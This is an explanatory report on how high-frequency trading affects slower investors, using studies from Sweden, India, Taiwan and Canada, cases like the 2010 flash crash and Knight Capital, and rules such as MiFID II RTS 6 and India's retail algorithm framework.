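An investment fund that wants to buy many shares has to split the order into small pieces, because a single large purchase would push up the price. Van Kervel and Menkveld studied 5,136 such orders from four institutions that traded Swedish shares between 2011 and early 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and consisted of 156 trades over a little more than four hours. The Swedish exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade, so the researchers could see how ten large high-frequency firms were trading at the same time.

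At first these firms took the other side of the order, selling while the fund was buying. If the order continued for more than about seven hours, they switched to buying and competed with the fund for shares. When the firms followed an order one standard deviation more heavily than usual, it cost the fund $4,480 more, or about 0.2% of an average order. That is roughly 40 times the cost of the London races for the same amount of trading.

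The comparison is rough because the firms may not have caused all of the $4,480. The orders they followed came mostly from funds with good information, and such orders move prices anyway. The firms' own gross profit rose by only $850. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim to have shown cause and effect, but they checked periods with similar market conditions when none of the four funds was trading. The firms' early selling also appeared in those periods, but their later buying did not, so the buying seems to be a response to the funds.

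Menkveld (2017) compares the funds to mice that know about the cats and "tiptoe slowly". The funds' share of trading fell by about half once the firms had turned. Funds can also hide orders in dark pools, private venues that often copy their prices from a public exchange, but the copied price can be out of date. A study cited in *Engineered Simultaneity* found that high-frequency firms were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of the dark-pool trades made at outdated prices. The sums may be small, since Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate of only £4.2 million a year for UK dark pools.

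When fast firms follow an informed fund, prices reach their true value sooner, but the fund earns less from its research. By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, this gives funds less reason to do research. Small investors may benefit, however. Van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that competing firms might accept losses early in an order for the chance to detect a large one, which would give everyone else better prices. They also point out that human brokers could exploit large orders long before high-frequency trading, and more easily, because they handled the orders.

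Detecting an order over seven hours takes skill at finding patterns, and a connection that is a few microseconds faster helps little. A slow AI agent could plausibly do it.

### Why US retail orders rarely meet a sniper

Most US retail investors' orders to trade shares immediately never reach an exchange. Brokers send them to wholesale dealers, which usually fill them from their own holdings at the best public price or slightly better. Wholesalers want these orders because retail customers seldom know something the dealer doesn't. Many wholesalers pay brokers to send them the orders, which is called payment for order flow.

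A wholesaler's customers can get a better price than the exchange offers and still pay more than they would if everyone traded on the exchange. In the earlier example of a contract worth $1 or nothing, 20 of every 100 traders were informed and the spread was 20 cents. If a wholesaler takes 40 of the 80 uninformed traders, one in three of the traders left on the exchange is informed, and the spread there widens to 33 cents. The wholesaler can then charge its customers a spread of 25 cents, which is less than 33 cents but more than the original 20. Real spreads are far smaller, but the mechanism is the same. Van Kervel and Menkveld mention payment for retail orders as an example of "cream skimming".

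Retail customers therefore avoid the races but still bear some of their cost. Wholesalers base their prices on the public ones, so a wider spread on the exchange tends to worsen the retail price too. Retail customers may also still be trading with high-frequency firms, since Citadel and Virtu, two of the ten firms in the Swedish study, are among the largest US wholesalers. But these firms act as market makers in retail trades, and a customer who accepts a current price has no outdated offer to snipe.

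A person who posts an offer and waits is more exposed. In 2015 and 2016, traders who relied on the combined US price feed saw a price change about 1,100 microseconds after it happened, according to *Engineered Simultaneity*, while those with direct feeds saw it within tens of microseconds. The combined feed has since become faster, but no person, and no AI agent that takes even a second to respond, could cancel in time with either feed. If retail agents leave many offers standing on exchanges, they will be in the same position as the slower firms in London.

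### Losses in Indian derivatives

Individuals in India trade options on the same exchanges as professional firms, and they lose far more than latency arbitrage could plausibly explain. An option is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index, at a future date. In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a study by the Indian markets regulator SEBI, Patankar and Rath (2026) calculated profits and losses for every group that trades options and futures on shares and share indices.

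| Group | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −₹979 billion | −₹722 billion |
| Firms trading their own money | +₹460 billion | +₹445 billion |
| Foreign investors | +₹311 billion | +₹139 billion |
| All others | +₹208 billion | +₹139 billion |

These figures exclude transaction costs, so one group's gains match another's losses. After costs, 87.7% of individuals lost money in the year to March 2026, and the average result was a loss of ₹117,000. About three-quarters of those whose income was known had declared less than ₹500,000 a year.

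SEBI attributes 99% of the profits of foreign investors and own-account firms to "algo entities". The study defines these as traders that placed at least one algorithmic order during the year, and it counts all of their profit. A foreign fund that used a broker's program once would qualify. The figure shows that traders who used algorithms made nearly all of these profits, but it doesn't establish that speed was the reason.

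Having software place some of their orders did not make individual traders profitable as a group. Individuals with at least one algorithmic order lost ₹517 billion over the two years, about 30% of all individual losses, although they made up only 15% of individuals in the second year. They may trade more than other people. Some of them also never chose to use an algorithm, because the algorithmic label includes customers whose broker closed their positions automatically at the end of the day.

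Much of the damage may come from the product and how people use it. On the day an option expires, a small move in the index can multiply the option's price or wipe it out, and 59% of trading in index options happened on expiry day. NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), a commentary on SEBI's research, links the losses to well-known behavioural biases. Patankar and Rath also cite a European review in which 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, another high-risk bet on prices. Customers usually trade these contracts with the company that sells them, so they can lose this often without any high-frequency firm competing against them.

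Ten firms earned about 75% of the profits that professional traders made on their own account. Patankar and Rath credit the largest firms with narrowing spreads and keeping offers available. That may be true, but profit figures can't show what individuals would have paid without those firms.

From November 2024, SEBI restricted weekly options and raised the minimum size of a contract. In the year to March 2026, 18% fewer individuals traded, and their combined loss before costs fell by 26%. But the average loss per person after costs rose by 2%, and the profits of own-account firms fell by only 3%. The study does not establish that the rules caused these changes. If the rules did cause them, they reduced combined losses mainly by keeping people out of the market, and did little for those who kept trading.

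## What controls does the law place on firms that trade by algorithm?

The main rules require firms to test their algorithms, block orders that look like mistakes and shut down programs that malfunction. Regulators adopted most of them after programs had caused large losses or sharp price swings within minutes. The rules do little to protect slower traders who lose money to software that works as its owner intended.

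### The flash crash of May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline at length.

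The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's market volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. Such a rule can raise its own sales target, because traders who buy these contracts and quickly resell them add to the volume. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the target was too. According to the official report, the fund had once needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order. It had traded partly by hand then and used programs that took account of price and time.

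High-frequency firms were among the first buyers, but they never hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to identify the 16 busiest accounts that bought and sold heavily while keeping their holdings small. Together these accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts. Just before the bottom they sold 2,000 contracts, and prices had their steepest drop of the crash, according to *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs*.

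By 2:45:28 p.m. the price had fallen 5.1%, and standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) could trigger one another. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction. Prices steadied, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

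Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades but not those below the 60% threshold, so someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

Other large investors also sold heavily. FOW reports that the large investors who were mainly selling sold about 80,000 contracts in total between 2:32 and 2:45, including 35,000 sold by the fund. In the published version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues find that the high-frequency accounts traded the same way while prices were collapsing as they had on the three previous days.

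A 2014 draft was more critical. It argued that high-frequency firms routinely take the last few contracts at the best price just before the price moves, which costs slower traders a little on a calm day and speeds up the fall in a crash. If that is right, a regulator would not have found a malfunctioning high-frequency program that afternoon. The draft recommended using short trading pauses more often, but opposed taxes and limits on high-frequency firms, arguing that the firms would pass the cost on to everyone else.

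### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a technician failed to install new code on one server. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the failure to 2003.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left it in the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.
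2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old on-switch for Power Peg. The technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
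5. When the first customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg switched on. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders to the exchanges.
6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which then began to do the same thing.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other people bought and sold at badly distorted prices.

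Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where these positions collected, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. At the morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in less than a second. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that did not display the limits.

### Checking an order before it leaves the broker

Knight broke the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) about a year after it first took effect in July 2011. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders from customers and from their own traders before the orders reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

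Suppose a customer with a $50,000 limit already holds $30,000 of shares and runs a program that orders 1,000 more at $10.02. The order costs $10,020, which would bring the total to $40,020, so the broker's software accepts it. If the program adds two zeros to the number of shares, the order would cost about $1 million, and the software rejects it. If the program sends the correct order twice, the second copy would bring the total to $50,040, so the software rejects that copy too.

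Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if the order-sending software failed. Its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this differed from certifying compliance. The SEC announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the mistake had cost.

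### Europe's rules for the life of an algorithm

The EU's MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, regulates trading algorithms as well as the orders they send. Its technical standard for trading firms, RTS 6, sets duties at each stage, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong at Knight.

| Stage | What RTS 6 requires | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests away from the live market, then a first live use with preset limits | Nobody retested Power Peg after 2005 |
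| Before each order | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages, and a cap on how often a strategy can repeat before a person re-enables it | The server repeated orders without limit |
| During trading | Monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds | Staff had to spot the problem on a screen |
| In an emergency | A kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect |
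| Afterwards | A yearly self-assessment | Reviews never considered a failure of this software |

A kill function prevents further trades but does not undo those already made. Using one well also requires knowing which program is at fault. Orders on EU exchanges therefore carry codes that identify the algorithm that made the trading decision and the algorithm that carried it out. High-frequency firms must keep records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years.

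Germany introduced some of these controls in May 2013 with its High-Frequency Trading Act. Firms that traded only their own money had not needed a licence, because they had no customers to protect. The act required them to get one if they used high-frequency methods. It also let supervisors demand information about their algorithms and required exchanges to make firms label algorithmic orders. MiFID II later extended the licensing requirement to the rest of the EU. With licensing, the regulator knows which firms to question and can revoke their permission to trade, though a licence does not stop any particular order.

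These duties also cover trading that is only partly automated. The EU regulator ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software sets even one feature of an order, such as its price, whether or not a person is involved, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. Software that only chooses where to send the order does not count. An AI tool that picks a price and waits for a trader's approval would therefore be covered. But RTS 6 applies to investment firms, so it affects a retail customer who runs an AI agent at home only through the broker.

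### Trading halts

Firms' own checks don't catch every error or panic, so exchanges can also stop trading. Since the flash crash, US exchanges have set a moving price band for each share. For most large companies, it is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market after falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500.

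The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence for halts, because the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed. It is only one case, though, and buyers might have returned anyway because prices were so low. Later experience is mixed. On 24 August 2015 the bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 US shares and funds, and many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because dealers could not price a fund while the shares it held were halted. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two of the first four days. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

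### India's rules for retail algorithms

India has the most detailed rules for ordinary people who trade by algorithm. The regulator, SEBI, set them out in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). After two delays, they took effect for all brokers on 1 April 2026.

When a customer uses an algorithm from an outside company, the law treats the broker as the principal and the company as its agent. The broker must handle complaints and get the exchange's permission for each algorithm. The program must run on the broker's own servers, according to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Each order carries an identifier issued by the exchange, which can use a kill switch to block every order with that identifier. If a thousand customers use the same faulty algorithm, the exchange can stop them all at once. It could not do the same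 for a thousand separately registered algorithms that rely on one AI model, because the identifier does not show which model an algorithm uses.

NSE also bars algorithms from using market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Each order must specify a price, so an algorithm can't sell regardless of price the way the fund's program did in 2010.

People who write their own algorithms face lighter rules. According to Finsec Law Advisors, they have to register a program only if it sends more than 10 orders a second to one exchange, although every order still gets a tag. This threshold depends on speed, like the six-bets-a-second definition in US racing, so a slow AI agent would stay below it however much money it managed.

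The lighter rules for "tech-savvy" investors have given brokers a reason to apply that category too broadly. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that NSE warned brokers in November 2026 against classifying ordinary investors this way. The category is only for people who develop algorithms using their own programming knowledge, and they must agree to give up access to the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by their algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get this undertaking may have to pay ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000. The penalty reaches that cap at 20 clients, so it may not deter a large broker. The definition may also be hard to apply now that people can ask a chatbot to write the program.

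The rules for outside providers are also hard to apply to AI agents. SEBI calls an algorithm a "black box" if users cannot see how it works, which describes any agent built on a language model. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. The circular does not address whether an agent that learns from its own trades has changed its logic. If learning counts as a change, the provider would have to keep re-registering the agent or stop it from learning. SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

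It is too early to know whether the framework protects anyone, because SEBI's latest figures on individual traders' losses end on 31 March 2026, the day before the rules became binding on every broker. Registration makes an algorithm easier to trace and stop, but it does not improve the algorithm's trading. Individuals who already used algorithms lost heavily, so there is little reason to expect large gains from access alone.

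### The American fight over source code

The CFTC tried and failed to introduce similar duties for US futures markets. Its Regulation AT, proposed in November 2015, would have required many firms that traded futures with their own money to register, test their algorithms and apply pre-trade limits. The most disputed clause would have made them store their source code and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena.

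Supporters argued that investigators would need the code to find out why a program had disrupted the market. Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable secret and that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became its chairman, objected that the government would get the code without justifying itself to a court. A revised proposal in November 2016 required a vote of the commissioners before staff could demand code, and limited registration to the busiest traders. Critics still objected, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020.

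In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three short principles that apply to exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, put every electronic order through pre-trade checks, and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Each exchange decides what its checks should be. This makes the principles easier to adapt to new technology, but it also lets an exchange decide how strictly to control its busiest traders even though it earns fees from them.

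An investigator would learn less from an AI agent's source code than from Power Peg's, where the fault was a misplaced counter. A language model's decisions depend on billions of numbers it learned in training, its instructions and whatever it has just read. To reconstruct a bad trade, the investigator would need records of all three.

### How well do the controls work?

European and British regulators have recently checked whether firms follow the rules, with uneven results. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a joint review of pre-trade controls that national regulators began in 2024. ESMA found that these regulators differed in how they supervised firms' pre-trade controls, governance, testing and use of outside suppliers. The briefing's guidance is non-binding, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, an analysis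 by the law firm CMS.

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of firms that trade their own money. CMS reports that most of these firms understood their duties, but that compliance varied significantly. The review added no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*.

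The FCA has also proposed moving RTS 7, which covers the resilience of exchanges, into its own handbook and revoking RTS 8, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. RTS 8 requires algorithmic market makers to keep offers open for at least half the trading day. It excuses them in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, so it would be of limited help in a crash like the one in 2010.

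These reviews measure compliance, not whether the controls prevent harm. Firms do not usually publish how many bad orders they block, so the best evidence comes from cases in which one got through. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell briefly in several European countries. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

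The controls prevented a catastrophe, since the bank sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order. But they still let through 24 times as much as the trader had intended, because he could dismiss a warning without reading all of it and no hard limit stopped the whole order. Like Knight, the bank had controls but had not set them up to catch this particular error. Rules that require controls seem to reduce the damage from mistakes, but how much depends on details that regulators often examine only after a failure.

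### Orders that pass every check

ESMA's guidance describes pre-trade controls as a way to prevent erroneous orders and malfunctions that could lead to disorderly markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). An order that profits from a slower trader usually involves no error or malfunction. In the earlier example of latency arbitrage, a fast firm bought a share for $10.02 just after news had made it worth $10.10. The order was small, its price was close to the market and the firm could afford it, so it would pass the Market Access Rule and every limit in RTS 6. A firm can also meet the requirements to hold a licence, test its software and flag its orders while regularly making such trades.

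The controls may slightly strengthen the largest firms. A firm has to pay for testing, monitoring and annual reviews whether it trades a little or a lot, and the fastest firms can afford equipment that runs the checks with the least delay.

The records may help slower traders more, because a regulator can use them to measure who loses to whom. The London study of these races depended on messages that only the regulator could demand, but regulators have to be willing to share such data. Kirilenko and colleagues write in their 2014 draft that the CFTC cut off academics' access after their first results appeared, and that this kept them from directly estimating what high-frequency firms cost slower market makers.

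## Can trading design and fees reduce the advantage of fast traders?

Exchanges can make speed less profitable by changing how they handle orders, but a blunt charge on fast firms can hurt small investors. When Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading, adverse selection rose by more than a third. When Canada began charging for every message sent to an exchange, market makers cut back and retail traders lost more.

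### One price for a batch of orders

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges process orders in batches rather than one at a time. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all the batch's trades at the single price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer.

In the earlier example of latency arbitrage, news made a share worth $10.10 while a dealer was still offering it at $10.02. If the dealer and three snipers are equally fast, the dealer's cancellation arrives first only one time in four. In an auction, the dealer only has to cancel before the interval ends. A dealer who is 100 microseconds slower than the snipers would still be too slow if the news came at the very end of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that would happen in about one in 1,000 price jumps.

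Suppose an AI agent that takes a full second to react has left 100 shares for sale at $10.02, and three firms each try to buy all of them. The agent would still be too slow to cancel the order, but the firms would have to outbid one another.

| Order of arrival | Most the firm will pay | On a continuous exchange | In an auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.05 | Buys at $10.02 | Buys nothing |
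| Second | $10.07 | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| Third | $10.09 | Buys nothing | Buys at $10.08 |

At $10.07, two firms want a total of 200 shares. At $10.08, only one still wants to buy, so $10.08 is the lowest price at which demand matches supply. The agent's owner loses two cents a share instead of eight, and the slowest firm gets the shares because it offered the most. If only one firm had noticed the news, nobody would have bid up the price.

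A pari-mutuel pool also pays everyone at one price, but people can gain by betting last because the odds are displayed while betting is open and nobody can make a bet conditional on the final odds. In Taiwan's auctions, by contrast, traders could set the worst price they would accept, and the exchange published the unfilled orders only after each auction.

One objection to auctions is that market makers must wait for the next auction to resell what they have bought. They bear the risk of a price change in the meantime and may charge for it. Another objection is that if one exchange adopts auctions, some traders may move to its competitors. Budish and colleagues argue, however, that auctions would increase the number of shares on offer and make small flash crashes less likely.

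### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that relied mainly on auctions until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones over three months well before the switch and three months after it.

| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to Korea |
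|---|---|
| Adverse selection | +36% |
| Displayed spread | +13% |
| Spread that traders actually paid | +5% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | −3% (weak evidence) |
| Trading volume | +6% |
| Price volatility | +5% |

Trading costs rose much less than adverse selection because the rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and profit, fell by 11%. This supports the objection about waiting, since market makers could now resell at any moment, though the data don't rule out other causes. In the least-traded third of stocks, trading costs did not change because this fall offset the rise in adverse selection.

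The average increase is about NT$0.57 on a purchase of NT$10,000, which is proportionally close to the 53 pence on £10,000 that races cost investors in London. Prices became little more accurate in return. Only one of four measures of price efficiency improved, and the other three showed no significant change.

The switch came in the first weeks of the pandemic, which disrupted markets everywhere. Korea is a reasonable comparison because it also had an early outbreak and a similar public health response, and the results held over several different periods. But Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports the opposite for Taiwan: spreads fell, and the number of shares on offer more than doubled. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. An auction has no continuous quotes, so Indriawan and colleagues had to estimate the spread from the best orders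 left unfilled after each auction. Citadel Securities has an interest in the answer because it makes markets on continuous exchanges, so the academic study deserves more weight.

Exchanges earn more fees when trading volume is higher, even if some of that volume comes from sniping. This may be why few exchanges have volunteered to hold frequent auctions. The US operator Cboe got permission in 2021 to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

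### Delaying every order, or only some

A speed bump is a deliberate delay between an order's arrival and its execution. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) points out that delaying every message by the same amount does not change who wins a race, because the messages stay in the same order.

The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but not the price updates its own computers make. Many of its customers use hidden orders whose price automatically follows the best price on other exchanges. When that price changes, IEX can move the hidden order before a sniper's message gets through the delay. A person who posts an ordinary visible offer gets no head start, because their cancellation goes through the same delay as the sniper's message.

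The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. It decided that a delay this short did not prevent fair access to the exchange's prices, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*. IEX then moved stocks to its new exchange in alphabetical order by ticker symbol, and *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) used the different start dates to measure the effect of the move. Trading costs and adverse selection fell on average, and costs fell most in stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. The results for price accuracy were mixed. The delay may not explain all of the improvement, because becoming an exchange also gave IEX's displayed prices legal protection, which barred other venues from trading at worse prices. A dissertation by Zhu (2022) also found that IEX's delay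 improved the wider market, but that a similar delay at NYSE American made little difference.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a different kind of delay in September 2015. The exchange holds most orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but exempts large offers that traders post for others to accept. Market makers can therefore cancel these offers immediately, while anyone trying to accept them has to wait.

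Suppose a fund wants to buy 1,000 shares and sends two orders at the same time, for 500 on Alpha and 500 on Toronto's main exchange. The Toronto order trades immediately, but Alpha delays the other. A fast market maker sees the Toronto trade and cancels its offer on Alpha before the fund's order gets through. When a retail order goes only to Alpha, there is no earlier trade to react to, so it trades as usual. The delay lets fast market makers avoid large, well-informed buyers and still trade with small, uninformed ones.

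Chen and colleagues found that after the change, once orders began to trade on any exchange, about two-thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha were withdrawn without trading, up from 15% before. Adverse selection fell by 0.6 cents a share on Alpha and rose by 0.3 cents elsewhere. Spreads across the whole market widened by about 0.2 cents, mostly in stocks where a single trade often uses up everything on offer at the best price.

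In *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), Anderson, Andrews and colleagues at the Bank of Canada and the Canadian regulator IIROC instead found no material change in market-wide trading costs. Large investors who used Alpha heavily did pay slightly wider spreads there, though more of their orders were filled. The researchers also found that Alpha did not draw retail orders away from the main exchanges. It seems to have taken them from smaller exchanges that also paid traders for accepting offers and already attracted retail customers. Their account of who moved is more convincing because they could see which trading desk had sent each order, and so could identify retail orders more reliably.

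In both studies, the effect of the delay is hard to isolate because Alpha also changed its fees and set minimum sizes for the exempt offers on the day the delay began.

### Canada's fee on messages

Canada provides the most direct test of whether slower traders gain when fast ones withdraw. On 1 April 2012, the regulator IIROC began charging for every order, change and cancellation, as well as for trades, to recover part of its costs. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compares trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange in the months before and after the change.

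A small group of traders that had been sending more than 80% of all messages cut that traffic by about 31%, and the average spread in the market widened by 9%. The researchers used brokers' identification codes to separate retail customers from institutions building large positions, then valued each group's trades at the day's closing price.

| Gain or loss per $10,000 traded | March | April | Statistically significant change? |
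|---|---|---|---|
| Retail traders, accepting offers | −$3.20 | −$4.30 | No |
| Retail traders, posting offers | −$1.60 | −$5.20 | Yes |
| Institutions, accepting offers | +$3.20 | +$7.20 | Yes |
| Institutions, posting offers | −$0.40 | −$1.20 | No |

Retail traders made 46% of their trades by value through offers they had posted, so the larger losses on those offers increased their overall losses. Institutions' total returns did not change significantly.

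Malinova and colleagues' revised abstract reports worse results for retail traders than the first version, which found no significant change in the cost of accepting offers. In the revised version, market spreads widened by 13%, the spreads retail traders paid widened by 9%, and 30% fewer of their orders to trade immediately went through. Retail traders did not benefit in either version.

Some large investors benefited. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) studied about 1.2 million institutional trades around the same change. The fixed part of the trading cost, which mostly reflects the spread, rose by about $3 per $10,000. The part that grows with trade size fell by 15%, because high-frequency firms could no longer adjust their offers as cheaply when they detected a large order. As a result, trades below about $2 million became more expensive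 and larger ones became cheaper. Investors with the best record of profitable trades gained the most, as the part of their cost that depends on size fell by 28%. Since mutual and pension funds make many of these trades, some of the benefit probably reached ordinary savers.

The fee hurt small traders because it discouraged market makers, which have to revise their offers whenever prices move. A sniper may need only one message to take an outdated offer. The traders who sent the most messages in Toronto did 74% of their trading through posted offers, and only about 3% of the volume they posted traded. The rain that disrupted US microwave links, by contrast, slowed firms that took outdated offers, and trading costs fell.

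The charge was small, at about $0.00022 a message. An average member of the message-heavy group, sending 250,000 messages a day, would have paid $55 a day. The charge per trade also rose, from roughly 2 cents to 5.5 cents. But traders did not know the rates in advance, because the rates depended on how many messages everyone sent. Some of the first month's withdrawal may therefore have been caution. Malinova and colleagues cite another study that used 19 months of data and still found wider spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange.

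The results for retail traders may not carry over to the United States. Canada makes brokers send retail orders to public markets, but US wholesalers fill most US retail orders privately and would pass on only part of any change in the exchange spread.

### Taxes in France and Italy

France and Italy applied their charges more narrowly. From 2012, France taxed high-frequency firms at 0.01% of the value of orders they changed or cancelled within half a second, but only on the portion that exceeded 80% of their orders. Italy followed in 2013 with a rate of 0.02% and a threshold of 60%. On a typical Canadian order of 200 shares worth about $4,000, the French tax would be 40 cents, more than 1,800 times Canada's message fee.

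France exempted market making from its tax, so the tax spared the kind of firm that Canada's fee discouraged. The French tax also applied only to firms operating in France, so competitors trading from London didn't owe it. An AI agent that waits a second before changing its offers would pay neither country's tax, however many it cancelled.

Both countries also introduced a tax on buying shares, but high-frequency firms pay almost none of it. The tax applies to net purchases over a day, so a firm that sells as many shares as it buys that day owes nothing. A saver who bought €10,000 of shares in a large French company and kept them owed €20 at the original rate of 0.2%. As a percentage of the purchase, that is about six times what the spread cost investors in London.

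The model in *Transaction Taxes in a Price Maker/Taker Market* (Rosenthal, Thomas and Wang, 2013) predicts that a tax on trades widens spreads by many times the amount of the tax and reduces trading, though the size of these effects depends on the model's assumptions. In his review *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, Jones (2013) accepts message fees where excessive messages impose costs on others, but warns that a message tax may have the same effects as a tax on trades. Taiwan taxes sales of shares at 0.3% but charges market makers half that rate to limit these effects.

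### Paying firms to post offers

Many exchanges give some of their fees back to the firms that post offers. If a person buys 100 shares from a standing offer, for example, the exchange might charge the buyer's broker 30 cents and pay 25 cents of that to the market maker who posted the offer. Some exchanges, including TSX Alpha after its redesign, do the reverse and pay the trader who accepts an offer.

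In principle, a market maker who receives a rebate of a quarter of a cent a share could pass it on by offering a price that much better, which would offset most of the buyer's fee. But most US shares trade in steps of one cent, so market makers often can't do this. *Pricing Liquidity in Electronic Markets*, a report for the UK government, notes that rebates add to high-frequency market makers' profits. Rebates also give brokers a reason to choose the exchange that pays them the most, which may not be the best one for the customer.

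In the Toronto data, the message-heavy traders lost about $1.80 per $10,000 on their posted offers, measured against prices five minutes later. The highest rebate was worth about $1.50, enough to cover most of that loss. These traders resemble a racing syndicate that loses on its bets and profits from the rebate, though the comparison is loose because they often resell within seconds and so may avoid much of the loss.

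Racing platforms pay rebates on everything a syndicate bets, including last-second bets that exploit other people's mistakes. Exchanges that reward posted offers pay a firm only when another trader accepts its offer. The firm therefore has to give others the chance to trade and risk adverse selection, which justifies a rebate better than volume alone does.

Volume tiers weaken this distinction. Many exchanges pay higher rebates per share to the members that trade the most. If the top rebate is 0.30 cents a share and the ordinary one is 0.20, a top-tier firm whose offers trade 10 million shares a day earns $10,000 a day more than it would at the ordinary rate. A smaller competitor earns less per share for the same offer. It can get a better rate by sending its orders through a larger member, but this adds to the larger member's volume.

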